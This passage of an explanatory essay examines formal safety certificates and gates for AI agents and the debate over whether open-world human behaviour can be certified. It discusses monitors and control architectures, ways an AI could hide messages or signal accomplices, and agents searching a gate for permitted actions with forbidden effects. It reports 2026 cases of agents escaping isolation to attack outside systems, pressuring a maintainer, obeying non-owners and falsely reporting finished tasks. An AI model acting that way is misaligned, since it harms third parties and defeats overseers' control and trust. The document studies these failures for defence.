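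Now suppose that 45 cases may arrive from outside every day. If they do, the backlog grows by at least five cases a day, even when the gate blocks everything the agent sends. A queue that starts empty passes the limit of 120 on day 25, and raising the limit to 1,200 only delays this until day 241. The deletion test from the shopping basket example gives the same result, because each pass removes the five largest remaining backlogs until none is left. The agent's honesty and skill make no difference, because the backlog can exceed the limit even if the agent does nothing.

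If the gate waits until the outside cases have arrived, it can admit up to 160 − b − w of the agent's cases. On a quiet day with 20 outside cases and a backlog of 120, it can admit 20 instead of five. But waiting doesn't help if 45 outside cases arrive every day, because the gate can't reduce the agent's cases below zero.

### Choosing the limits

The engineer has to choose how many outside cases the certificate should allow for.

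| Most outside cases in a day | Can the gate keep the backlog within 120? | Agent's cases it can admit every day, whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | 20 |
| 35 | Yes | 5 |
| 40 | Yes | 0 |
| 45 | No | None |

Wide limits are easier to believe, but they may leave the agent with no work or leave no safe set. Narrow limits give a stronger result that depends more heavily on the assumption. If the company assumes that at most 35 cases arrive per day, and 45 arrive on a day that starts with a backlog of 120, the backlog can reach 130 even though the gate followed its rule.

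Changing the form of the limit sometimes helps more than changing its size. Suppose the company can't rule out 60 outside cases on any given day, but is confident that no five-day week brings more than 175. A daily limit of 60 alone would leave no safe set. With the weekly limit, the worst run within a week is three days with 60, 60 and 55 cases, which adds 55 to the backlog. If the week starts with at most 65 cases and the gate admits none from the agent, the backlog peaks at 120 or less, and at most 55 cases remain on Friday evening. Because 55 is below 65, a safe set exists, with some room for the agent's cases. The state must now also include the day of the week and the number of outside cases so far that week.

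More elaborate systems can also have no safe choice. Blanchini and Miani (2015), in *Set-Theoretic Methods in Control*, describe a small network in which a controller sets some flows and an opponent chooses the demands. They calculate which total flows the controller can achieve whatever the opponent does, and note that there may be none. For a single flow, a controller that can adjust by 10 units cannot offset demands that vary by 12. If the two cooperated, they could reach many more totals. A worst-case certificate models everyone as an opponent, which is sensible for fraudsters but can be far too pessimistic for colleagues who would slow down if asked.

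Even when a safe set exists, finding it can take a lot of computation. Blanchini and Miani explain that sets with flat sides can approximate any bounded convex set to any accuracy, but the number of sides may grow without limit. Rungger and Tabuada offer two methods for linear systems. One approximates the largest robust controlled invariant set from outside and allows arbitrarily small violations of the constraints. The other approximates it from inside, and an engineer needs this method when no violation is acceptable.

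Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handling human behaviour in a similar way. They doubt anyone could build a model of a person that is both highly accurate and understandable. Instead, the world model can include a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier must check the specification against all of them. The engineer can still use much tighter models for sensors and software.

For the invoice agent, the engineer might assume that a supplier can send any text at any time but cannot change the company's payment records. If the engineer can justify that assumption, a spending cap is easy to certify. But the engineer cannot certify that the agent pays every supplier on time, because the assumption allows a supplier to never send its bank details.

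### Contracts between components

Someone, often another part of the same organization, has to ensure that no more than 35 outside cases arrive. An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption about a component's surroundings with a guarantee about the component itself. The component meets its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumption does. The engineer can then check each component separately and combine the results, which is usually much easier than analysing the whole system at once.

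The company could divide the backlog problem into three contracts:

- The intake desk passes on at most 35 outside cases a day.
- The reviewers clear 40 cases on any day that starts with a backlog of at most 120. With a larger backlog, they spend so much time answering questions about delays that they clear only 30.
- The gate keeps the evening backlog at or below 120, assuming that it was at or below 120 in the morning and that the desk and the reviewers meet their contracts.

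The argument is sound even though the reviewers and the gate depend on each other, because each guarantee relies only on something earlier. If the morning backlog is at most 120, the reviewers clear 40 cases, so the evening backlog is at most 120 and the next day starts within the limit. The only remaining step is to check the backlog on the first morning.

Circular contracts prove nothing if each relies on the other at the same moment. Suppose two agents label the same change of bank details as genuine or fraudulent, and each agent's contract guarantees that its label is correct if the other's is. If both label a fraudulent change as genuine, both still meet their contracts, because each contract's assumption was false. An engineer who overlooked this circularity when combining the guarantees would wrongly conclude that both labels are always correct.

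A single broken assumption can also do lasting damage. Suppose the backlog is 120 and the desk passes on 50 cases one day, 15 over its limit of 35. The gate has admitted five of the agent's cases, so the day ends with a backlog of 135. The reviewers now clear only 30 cases a day. If 35 outside cases keep arriving daily, the backlog grows by five a day forever, even if the gate blocks all of the agent's cases.

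Some slack between the contracts prevents this. If the gate is set to keep the backlog at or below 100, the same bad day ends with 115 cases. The reviewers can still clear 40 a day, and the backlog returns to 100 three days later. The agent loses nothing in the long run, because the gate can still admit five cases a day at the lower limit.

Contracts are harder to write for components that nobody can specify. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend dividing a safety proof into obligations for individual components, but acknowledge that many AI components have no formal specification. They cite techniques that automatically infer how to divide a system and what contracts the parts should meet. In the backlog example, the engineer needs no contract for the agent because the gate's guarantee relies on assumptions about people and none about what the agent sends.

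In *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, a 2019 post to a system-safety mailing list, Jackson argues that designers must state their assumptions about the environment and assess the risk that each one fails. His example is Apollo 11, whose designers couldn't control the solar system but knew the relevant part of it well enough. The risks add up, so if a combined claim depends on twenty assumptions that each have a 1% chance of failing within a year, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 20%.

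An environment may also change because of the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them. Similarly, customers might report more doubtful payments once they notice the company responds quickly.

### Quantities that are unknown but fixed

Some unknown quantities are constant. For example, a tool may have a fixed failure rate that nobody has measured precisely. Mallik and Žikelić's certificates include the unknown quantity in the state and cover a family of Markov decision processes (systems that satisfy the Markov condition), one for each possible value of that quantity.

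Let q be the unknown quantity and V(s, q) the certificate. V must meet the supermartingale conditions from the alert example for every q in the stated range, but its values are scaled differently. Proving that the system avoids failure with probability at least p requires V to be at most 1 in every starting state and at least 1/(1 − p) in every failure state. Mallik and Žikelić's program writes V as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and uses a solver to find coefficients that satisfy every condition. The program requires the system's equations to be polynomials too.

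Some certificates hold for every strategy, while others show only that a suitable strategy exists. In the second case, the strategy may depend on q, which can make the result useless to an agent that doesn't know q. Suppose q determines which of two bank accounts belongs to the supplier and which to a fraudster. For each value of q there is a safe strategy, which is to pay the supplier's account, but an agent that doesn't know q can't follow it. For a gate, the useful certificate is the one that holds for every strategy, because the agent may choose any action the gate permits.

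The program can also find how wide the limits may be. It starts with the whole range of q and tries to prove either that the system meets its goal or that it can't. If it can prove neither, it splits the range in half and tries again on each half. The result shows which parts of the range have a certificate, which can't have one, and which remain undecided.

All the tests use variants of one random walk on a line:

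s′ = s + a + q₁ + q₂r.

Here a is an action between 0 and 0.6, r is a random number between −0.75 and 0.25, and q₁ and q₂ are unknown quantities between −1 and 1. The walk starts between 2 and 3, and the program has to find the values of q₁ and q₂ for which some strategy reaches 90 with probability at least 90%. With the better solver, the program settled at least 87.5% of the range in under three minutes for two of the three variants. For the third, it settled 85% in about a minute and a half but could not reach 87.5% within fifteen minutes. The largest templates had 11 unknown coefficients. Mallik and Žikelić name scalability as a problem for later work, and an agent with many facts in its state would be a much larger problem than these.

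One published certificate is easy to confirm. With q₂ at 1 and q₁ between 0.25 and 0.5, always choosing a = 0.6 moves the walk up by at least 0.1 at every step, so it is certain to reach 90. Another certificate seems to be wrong. It is supposed to show that, for q₁ between −0.25 and −0.125, the walk stays at or below 90 with probability at least 10% under every strategy. It requires that the expected position never rises, but r averages −0.25, so an action of 0.6 raises the expected position by 0.6 + q₁ − 0.25, which is at least 0.1 for these values of q₁. The condition holds for every action only if q₁ is at most −0.35. This kind of mistake is easy to find because anyone can check a certificate's conditions without knowing how the program produced it.

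The proof also requires q to stay fixed. If the arrival probability in the alert example rises from 0.2 to 0.3 during the task, the value of a certificate that depends on q jumps and the proof no longer holds. To allow for such changes, the engineer has to treat the arrival probability as a disturbance and use the weaker function for 0.3 throughout.

### When the engineer is unsure of the limits

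An engineer may think 35 outside cases a day is probably the maximum but be unwilling to rely on it. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning would require a probability for every possible pattern of arrivals. Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism allows less detailed hypotheses, each a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst distribution in the set. Dalrymple and colleagues cite her 2021 work among the mathematical tools for modelling human behaviour.

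Suppose the engineer gives 90% probability to the hypothesis that at most 35 outside cases arrive each day, in any pattern, and 10% to the hypothesis that up to 45 may arrive. Under the 35-case hypothesis, the gate always keeps the backlog within 120. Under the 45-case hypothesis, the worst pattern is certain to break the limit within a year. The bound on the probability of failure is therefore

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 10%.

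This is less pessimistic than taking the worst case over both hypotheses, which gives 100%, and the engineer doesn't have to predict how cases will arrive within each limit. But the 10% is only as reliable as the engineer's judgement, and experience may do little to improve it. A hundred days with at most 35 cases each would not rule out the 45-case hypothesis, because that hypothesis also allows quiet days. A single day with 40 cases would eliminate the 35-case hypothesis and raise the bound to 100%.

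### Checking assumptions while the agent runs

The company can monitor whether its assumptions hold and switch to a backup if they don't, as in the self-driving car that Dalrymple and colleagues sketch. For the backlog, the monitor only has to count the outside cases, since a 36th case in a day means the assumption has failed.

Whether that is early enough depends on how much room is left. If the day started with 120 cases and the gate has already admitted five from the agent, the monitor can't prevent a backlog of 130 when 45 outside cases arrive. Suppose instead that the gate aims for at most 110 cases, and the company can bring in extra reviewers the next morning to clear 60 cases a day. The day with 45 outside arrivals then ends with exactly 120 cases, and the backlog starts to fall the next day.

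The backup works only if no more than 45 outside cases arrive on the first day. This assumption is weaker than the original limit of 35, so it is more likely to hold. The company could add a second backup for days with more than 45 cases, but the last backup will always depend on an assumption that no other backup covers.

Assumptions about probabilities take much longer to check than a daily maximum, which one extra case disproves. Distinguishing an arrival probability of 0.3 from one of 0.2, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes about 200 steps. When the probability is 0.3, a task that starts with three alerts lasts between seven and eight steps on average, so the company would complete about 27 tasks under an invalid certificate before it could expect to notice.

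Monitors also can't check assumptions about things they can't observe. If the invoice agent assumes that nobody has taken over a supplier's mailbox, the company may discover a takeover only when the real supplier asks why the payment hasn't arrived. The monitor can then stop further payments to that account, but it can't recover the first one. Assumptions behind an irreversible action therefore have to be checked before the agent acts.

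The check should also come as late as possible before the action, because an approval can go out of date. Wu and colleagues note that evidence may expire, the company may adopt a new policy, or the agent may alter the action after someone has approved it. In their system, the gate checks the conditions again when the agent uses its grant, and refuses if evidence is missing, expired or conflicting. They also ran 100 trials in which one process tried to revoke a grant while another tried to use it, and every trial ended in a valid state.

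This catches a manager's approval that has since lapsed, but not a fraudster who controls the supplier's mailbox, because every document he sends can be current and consistent at the gate's final check.

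## The objection that an open world has no closed dynamics to certify

The fraudster who controls the supplier's mailbox gets past the gate because the engineer's model assumed that nobody could take the mailbox over. Critics of certificates for AI think such cases are typical. In their view, an agent that deals with people works in an open world, where influences that nobody has modelled can always move the state. The closed dynamics that a certificate needs would then not exist. The argument has five premises:

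1. A certificate covers only the courses of events that its model allows.
2. Many important harms pass through people, institutions and other AI systems.
3. No state that is small enough to compute with captures how these behave.
4. People and attackers adapt to the agent and its gate.
5. Limits wide enough to allow for all this leave no useful safe set.

If all five premises are true, no certificate can cover the important harms and still let the agent do useful work. But they are not equally strong, and defenders of certificates accept some of them.

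### Proofs about a model

Nobody disputes that a proof covers only its model. Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain bugs, but no proof that the lander would land, or even that a short circuit would not stop the computer.

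Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar criticism of guaranteed-safe AI. He maintains a software-testing library with about a million users. He likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much for it. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone then has to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why.

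The main reply comes from Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe AI paper. In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Ammann (2025) argues that the model must be sound but need not be complete. A model is sound if everything it implies is true, and complete if it implies everything that is true. A model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be sound without predicting the temperature. Dalrymple and colleagues also say that a world model need not be complete, and that the detail it needs depends on the safety specification and on where the system will work. For the car approaching the wall, it was enough to know that the brakes always slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second.

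Incomplete models have helped engineers build much safer structures. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

This answers the complaint that models leave things out, but not the complaint that nobody has shown them to be sound. Soundness is a claim about the world, so no proof inside the model can establish it. Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage, since a company can check an assumption such as "at most 35 cases a day" only if someone has written it down. But the reply shows only that the alternatives have the same problem, and it gives the company no reason to believe the assumption.

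### Harm that passes through people

Ammann largely accepts the premise about people. She considers guaranteed-safe AI best suited to areas that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She thinks it is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their combined behaviour predictable. She does not recommend it for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for safety to be formally specified.

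A power grid shows when large numbers make behavior predictable. Suppose each of a million households independently has a 1% chance of running a 2-kilowatt heater at any moment. Average demand is 20 megawatts with a standard deviation of 0.2 megawatts, so an operator who plans for 21 megawatts will almost always have enough. Now suppose an AI system tells every household that prices will rise at six o'clock, and a tenth of them turn on their heaters just before then. Demand reaches 200 megawatts. The prediction assumed that households act independently, and an agent that communicates with all of them can make that assumption false.

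Part of Ammann's case for the approach concerns harms that pass through software. She cites seL4, an operating system kernel that engineers have formally verified in full. She argues that securing software and infrastructure in this way would limit the damage any hostile person or AI system could do, and that many narrow applications together could provide broad protection.

Hatfield-Dodds replied to Ammann in a comment that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the method is feasible, but cite the dangers of near-future AI in general when they argue that it is important. He acknowledges that these are often different advocates, but the criticism applies to Ammann's own proposal. She wants to contain AI systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology, and they could do this through natural language, which she considers too open to specify. For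 example, an agent could persuade an employee to reveal a password even if the server is verified.

But harm that passes through people may have to pass through software again before it is complete. A fraudster can deceive an employee with words, but he gets the money only when the bank makes a transfer, and a gate can limit transfers. The premise is strongest for harms that are complete once someone has read a message, as when the reader learns a patient's diagnosis or believes a false accusation, because the gate then has no later action to block.

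### Whether people fit into a state

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from 0 to 5 by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The invoice agent would need different levels for different parts of its surroundings.

| Level | World model | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | The company trusts the agent's training |
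| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A language model plays the suppliers |
| 2 | Learned models of cause and effect, tested against models that people have made | An AI system proposes causes of payment fraud, and researchers compare them with published ones |
| 3 | Models of cause and effect that human experts fully audit | Fraud specialists check every proposed cause |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | A proof covers the hardware that runs the gate |
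| 5 | None; the specification holds in every possible world | The gate's arithmetic never lets its recorded total exceed the cap |

They suggest mixing the levels, because social phenomena don't allow the rigour one might want for sensors. The certificate's weakest assumptions would therefore concern suppliers and employees.

A model that predicts people well may still be a poor basis for a certificate. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) distinguishes predicting what usually happens from knowing what would happen if someone deliberately changed the conditions. In her example, a model learns that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer also needs to know how a particular car's safety changes when visibility worsens or its sensors become less reliable.

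The same problem arises with payments. Suppose staff phone suppliers only when an email looks odd. In the company's logs, fraud will then be more common among requests that led to a phone call. A model could use the calls to predict fraud accurately, but this correlation is no reason to stop calling. Like a decision to stop calling, the agent's actions and the gate's rules are deliberate changes, so a certificate must account for their effects.

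Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general argument that good enough models must be possible. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably. If an AI system can do that, the world must be predictable enough for someone to model accurately.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because a certificate requires knowledge that a successful plan does not. An agent that wants to manipulate a company needs only one employee who will believe it, and can try another if the first refuses, whereas the certificate has to cover every employee. An AI system might also predict people well using a model that no person can understand or audit.

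### What known physics can settle

One ambitious proposal is to derive the world model from physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that although physics is unfinished, current theories are completely accurate in some domains. The lack of a complete theory of quantum gravity, for example, seems irrelevant to today's AI systems. A proof based on current theories would be reliable as long as the specification also kept the system inside those domains. They name the enormous amount of computation this would take as a main challenge.

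They also concede that perfect knowledge of physical laws would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which nobody can deduce from the laws alone. Dickson makes this a central objection, arguing that a proof about the real world needs data on its starting conditions as well as its laws. Ammann replies that a model does not need complete data if it is only used to show that some quantity stays within a limit.

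DNA synthesis became the main test case in this dispute. Hatfield-Dodds criticizes a proposal, which he attributes to Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, that synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He says this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists do not know what all the DNA in the human body does, so a list of its possible effects would be incomplete.

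Ammann proposes proving something narrower. She suggests that one could show a virus cannot infect people by checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus is not infectious. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it does not require a simulation of the whole body.

The test saves a lot of computation, but it is sound only if the list of surface proteins is complete and the model of their interactions never misses a dangerous pair. It also checks only whether a sequence can infect a human cell, so a sequence that passes might still produce a poison or harm crops.

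Commenting on Ammann's post, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark were proposing that a biosafety board list the permitted sequences, not that a machine work out which ones are safe. The synthesis machine would make only the sequences on the list. The proof would have to show that the machine obeys the list, which is a question about hardware and software rather than biology. The board can still make a mistake, but an AI system that controls the machine's input cannot add a sequence to the list.

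Physics helps even less with human behaviour. A delivery cannot arrive before it has had time to travel, and a machine cannot use more energy than its supply provides, but no law of physics stops a supplier from typing any particular sentence. A model that assumed only physical law would therefore be sound but would rule out almost nothing that matters to the invoice agent.

Engineers often replace physics with a simpler approximation. Ammann points to a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, and the researchers got good results by representing it with three extra springs. The robot could beat most humans, but, as Ammann notes, the approximation has no certified limit on its error. A certificate requires such a limit, even though a model that is usually right is enough to win most games.

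### A fraud rule that changes the fraud

Using a model of people can also make it inaccurate. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past statistical relationships are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy, because people change their behaviour in response to it. This argument is now called the Lucas critique. In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced a related idea in machine learning, performative prediction, where predictions change the data they are meant to predict.

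Suppose a company's logs contain 100 fraudulent payment requests a year, all for new accounts. Eighty ask for $8,000 and twenty ask for $2,000, and the company loses $680,000. It then requires staff to phone the supplier before paying $5,000 or more to a new account. Suppose these calls always expose fraud. Based on the logs, only the twenty small frauds would still succeed, so the loss should fall to $40,000.

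Then the fraudsters learn about the rule, and all 100 ask for $4,900. The company loses $490,000, about twelve times what it expected. If it uses the new logs to lower the threshold to $4,000, the predicted loss is zero. But the fraudsters then ask for $3,900, and the company loses $390,000.

To write this generally, let D(θ) be the distribution of requests when the threshold is θ, and let L(θ, D) be the yearly loss with threshold θ when requests follow D. Data from the old rule estimate

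L(θ_new, D(θ_old)),

but what the company will lose is

L(θ_new, D(θ_new)).

For the first rule these are $40,000 and $490,000. Collecting more logs makes the estimate of the first quantity more precise but does not narrow the gap between the two. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated updates eventually converge if the loss function is well behaved and the data respond weakly enough to each change. But convergence does not guarantee a small loss, and these fraudsters respond strongly, lowering their requests by a dollar for each dollar the threshold falls.

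This is a serious problem for any certificate whose probabilities come from logs. Dalrymple and colleagues recognize it and say that developers should assume such shifts will occur, because powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations. They see adaptation as a reason to prefer proofs to tests. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users found ways around its precautions within a day. A worst-case proof covers every attack that its world model permits, including those that testers would not have tried.

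The fraud example partly supports them. Suppose the gate allows at most $10,000 a year in total to accounts that nobody has confirmed by phone. This limits the loss from unconfirmed accounts to $10,000 whatever amounts the fraudsters ask for, because the proof doesn't depend on predicting their requests. If the company also has 300 genuine payments to new accounts each year, averaging $1,000, the cap covers about ten typical payments. Staff have to check the other 390 requests by phone, which takes 65 hours a year at ten minutes per call.

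The fraudsters can adapt again by taking over a supplier's phone number or imitating an employee's voice. The cap on unconfirmed payments still holds, but they now steal the money through accounts that the company believes it has confirmed. The certificate relies on those confirmations being correct, and the fraudsters now attack that assumption. A bridge designer can accept a small risk that an assumption is wrong because the wind does not target weak points. An attacker who knows the assumptions behind a gate can search for a case in which one fails and exploit it repeatedly.

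An agent may adapt as well. Ray's experiments suggested that a blocked call can lead an agent into an attack it would otherwise have avoided. If the agent can find out how the gate works, it can look for permitted actions with the same effect as the forbidden ones.

### Whether wide limits leave anything to do

The cap on unconfirmed payments is a counterexample to the last premise. With the cap in place, fraudsters can request anything and the company can still pay its suppliers, because the gate controls the variable that measures the loss.

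The gate has no such variable for messages. If the engineer assumes that a reader may do anything after receiving an email, any email could lead to harm, so the gate has to block them all. To permit some, the engineer has to rule out some reactions, and those limits must hold for every reader. Hatfield-Dodds calls the claim that useful sound limits are feasible "risible". Another commenter on Ammann's post asked how one would construct a sound limit on human psychology, or specify that an AI system must not exploit that psychology.

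The main ways defenders can narrow the problem are to restrict the AI system's tasks, to certify only its interface with the world, or to deliberately overestimate the range of its effects, as in Ammann's test for viruses.

Restricting the tasks can remove people from the dynamics almost entirely. Omohundro describes AI systems that receive a formal problem and return a solution, along with a proof that the solution meets the specification. A simple program checks the proof before the solution has any effect in the world. This could work for designing a circuit or translating a program into another language.

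Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the restriction would last. In a minute, a programmer could turn such a tool into an agent by writing a loop that asks it for the best action, has a robot carry that action out, and repeats. He also expects purpose-built software to perform worse than machine learning on the tasks where learning works best. These are arguments about what people will build, so they do not invalidate a certificate for a company that keeps its own system restricted. But they are reason to think that many companies will choose systems without one.

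If an AI system has to communicate with people, the engineer can instead limit how much it communicates. A capable system could hide a harmful message inside an apparently correct answer, so Ammann proposes proving that the answer is correct and that it is the only correct answer. The system can then only give that answer or decline, so each use conveys at most one bit of information beyond the answer.

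The limit grows with use, since 20 questions allow 2²⁰, or about a million, patterns of answering and declining. One commenter suggested assuming that people are safe from manipulation by fewer than N bits and allowing at most N uses, but admitted that nobody knows a good value for N. The system might also send information through how long it takes to answer. More fundamentally, the number of bits does not measure harm, since a single bit can be enough to signal an accomplice to act.

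Few office tasks have a unique answer. If 1,024 different replies to a supplier would all be acceptable, choosing one of them conveys ten bits. Ammann suggests limiting this number where uniqueness is impractical, which would let the agent choose from, say, eight standard replies, conveying three bits each time. That could work for confirming receipt of an invoice, but not for negotiating a contract.

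Over-covering can also apply to time. Dickson expects guarantees about the physical world to last for short periods at best. In reply, Ammann describes the black-box simplex architecture, which has two controllers. An advanced controller runs the system while a monitor checks about two steps ahead. A simpler baseline controller takes over if the next steps would lead to a state from which it could not recover the system.

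The engineer therefore doesn't have to predict the advanced controller's behaviour over a long period, but must know that the baseline works from every recoverable state, and this may itself require a long-term guarantee. A simple autopilot might serve as the baseline for an aircraft, but no baseline exists for the agent that has emailed someone's medical details to a stranger.

In this exchange with Ammann, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this unfair because the paper was less than a year old. Researchers have since partially answered the objection by building several of the gates described earlier. But these gates control payments, permissions and simulated file systems, and none gives a sound limit on how a person will react to a message.

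### Three cases from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

The case refutes the assumption that these agents could not affect each other or the outside world, so any model with a separate, closed state for each agent would have been wrong from the start. If such a model gave each of 1,200 agents an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, it would predict about 12 participants and assign almost no probability to 700.

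Dickson asked how anyone can know that the machine described in a proof is the machine in front of them. Ammann proposed using cryptography to tie the proof to a particular system, and hardware that reveals tampering. These measures can establish which program is running, but an engineer must also check that the description of its connections is correct. The incident does not show that isolation is impossible, nor does it invalidate any certificate that allows the agents to communicate and limits their actions at a point they cannot bypass.

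A second case shows that a task can affect people it does not name. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents had pressured a real maintainer of a software project. A state that contained only the agent's files and its user would have had no variable for the maintainer. A certificate about those files could still be correct, and so could a rule that the agent may send messages only to people on a fixed list, as long as the gate controls every way of sending them.

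*Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports case studies from a live test in which researchers interacted with agents that had email accounts and persistent memory. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some reported that they had finished a task when the system's state showed otherwise. These cases show that instructions do not always come from someone with authority and that an agent's own report cannot serve as the state. Neither failure affects a gate that verifies the owner's identity separately and reads the result from the system's records.

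A single case can refute an assumption that something never happens, but it is little evidence of how often that thing happens, so none of these cases can supply a probability for a certificate. All three also concern assumptions about particular systems. They make it unreasonable to accept isolation, a fixed set of affected people or an honest report without checking, but they are not evidence that every possible model will fail.

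### Three different conclusions

Critics and defenders sometimes argue about different claims because the objection could support the conclusion that no certificate is possible, that no certificate covers all harm, or that present models do not justify one.

The objection does not show that certificates are impossible for agents in an open world. A spending cap enforced at a payment gate has closed dynamics, even though the world around the gate is open. Ensuring that every payment goes through the gate is a much smaller task than predicting what people will do.

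The claim that no certificate covers all harm is much better supported. Every certificate needs a failure set, and nobody has written one that includes all the ways to hurt a person. Even with such a set, the engineer would need bounds on how people respond to what the agent tells them.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) concerns a different problem, although its mathematical result seems to support this claim. It argues that no fixed, finite verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy. The limit applies to compliant cases of arbitrarily high Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. More computing power does not remove this limit.

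This means that some safe actions will lack a certificate, not that harmful actions will receive one. A gate that permits payments to 40 known accounts and blocks everything else also fails to certify many safe payments, but that doesn't make it less secure. The paper itself recommends evidence for each case instead of one verifier for all cases, as when an agent must attach a proof to each action.

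Whether present models justify a certificate depends on the harm. For a spending cap, the model consists mainly of the gate's own program and the payment system, which engineers can inspect. For deception or manipulation, the model would have to include sound limits on human reactions, and none of the proposals above provides limits that are both believable and narrow enough to be useful. A company that claimed a certificate against deception or manipulation today would be relying on an assumption it cannot support.

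This last conclusion could change as models improve. Delgrange wants agents to learn world models that a program can analyse formally, and to detect and correct departures from the specification as they work. He points to existing methods that use a learned model to guarantee that a new policy is a safe improvement on the old one. Correction helps most when the first departure does little damage, and it comes too late if the agent learns that its model of a supplier was wrong only after it has paid a fraudster.

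Dickson and Ammann disagree about how much AI will help. Dickson expects AI to get better at finding proofs but sees less evidence that it will soon produce accurate models and specifications, which he considers the harder part. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft parts of a model, suggest changes and search for counterexamples, while people check the result. Such an assistant could have warned the engineer that someone might take over a supplier's mailbox. It would lengthen and improve the list of possible outcomes, but its failure to find another omission would not prove the list complete.
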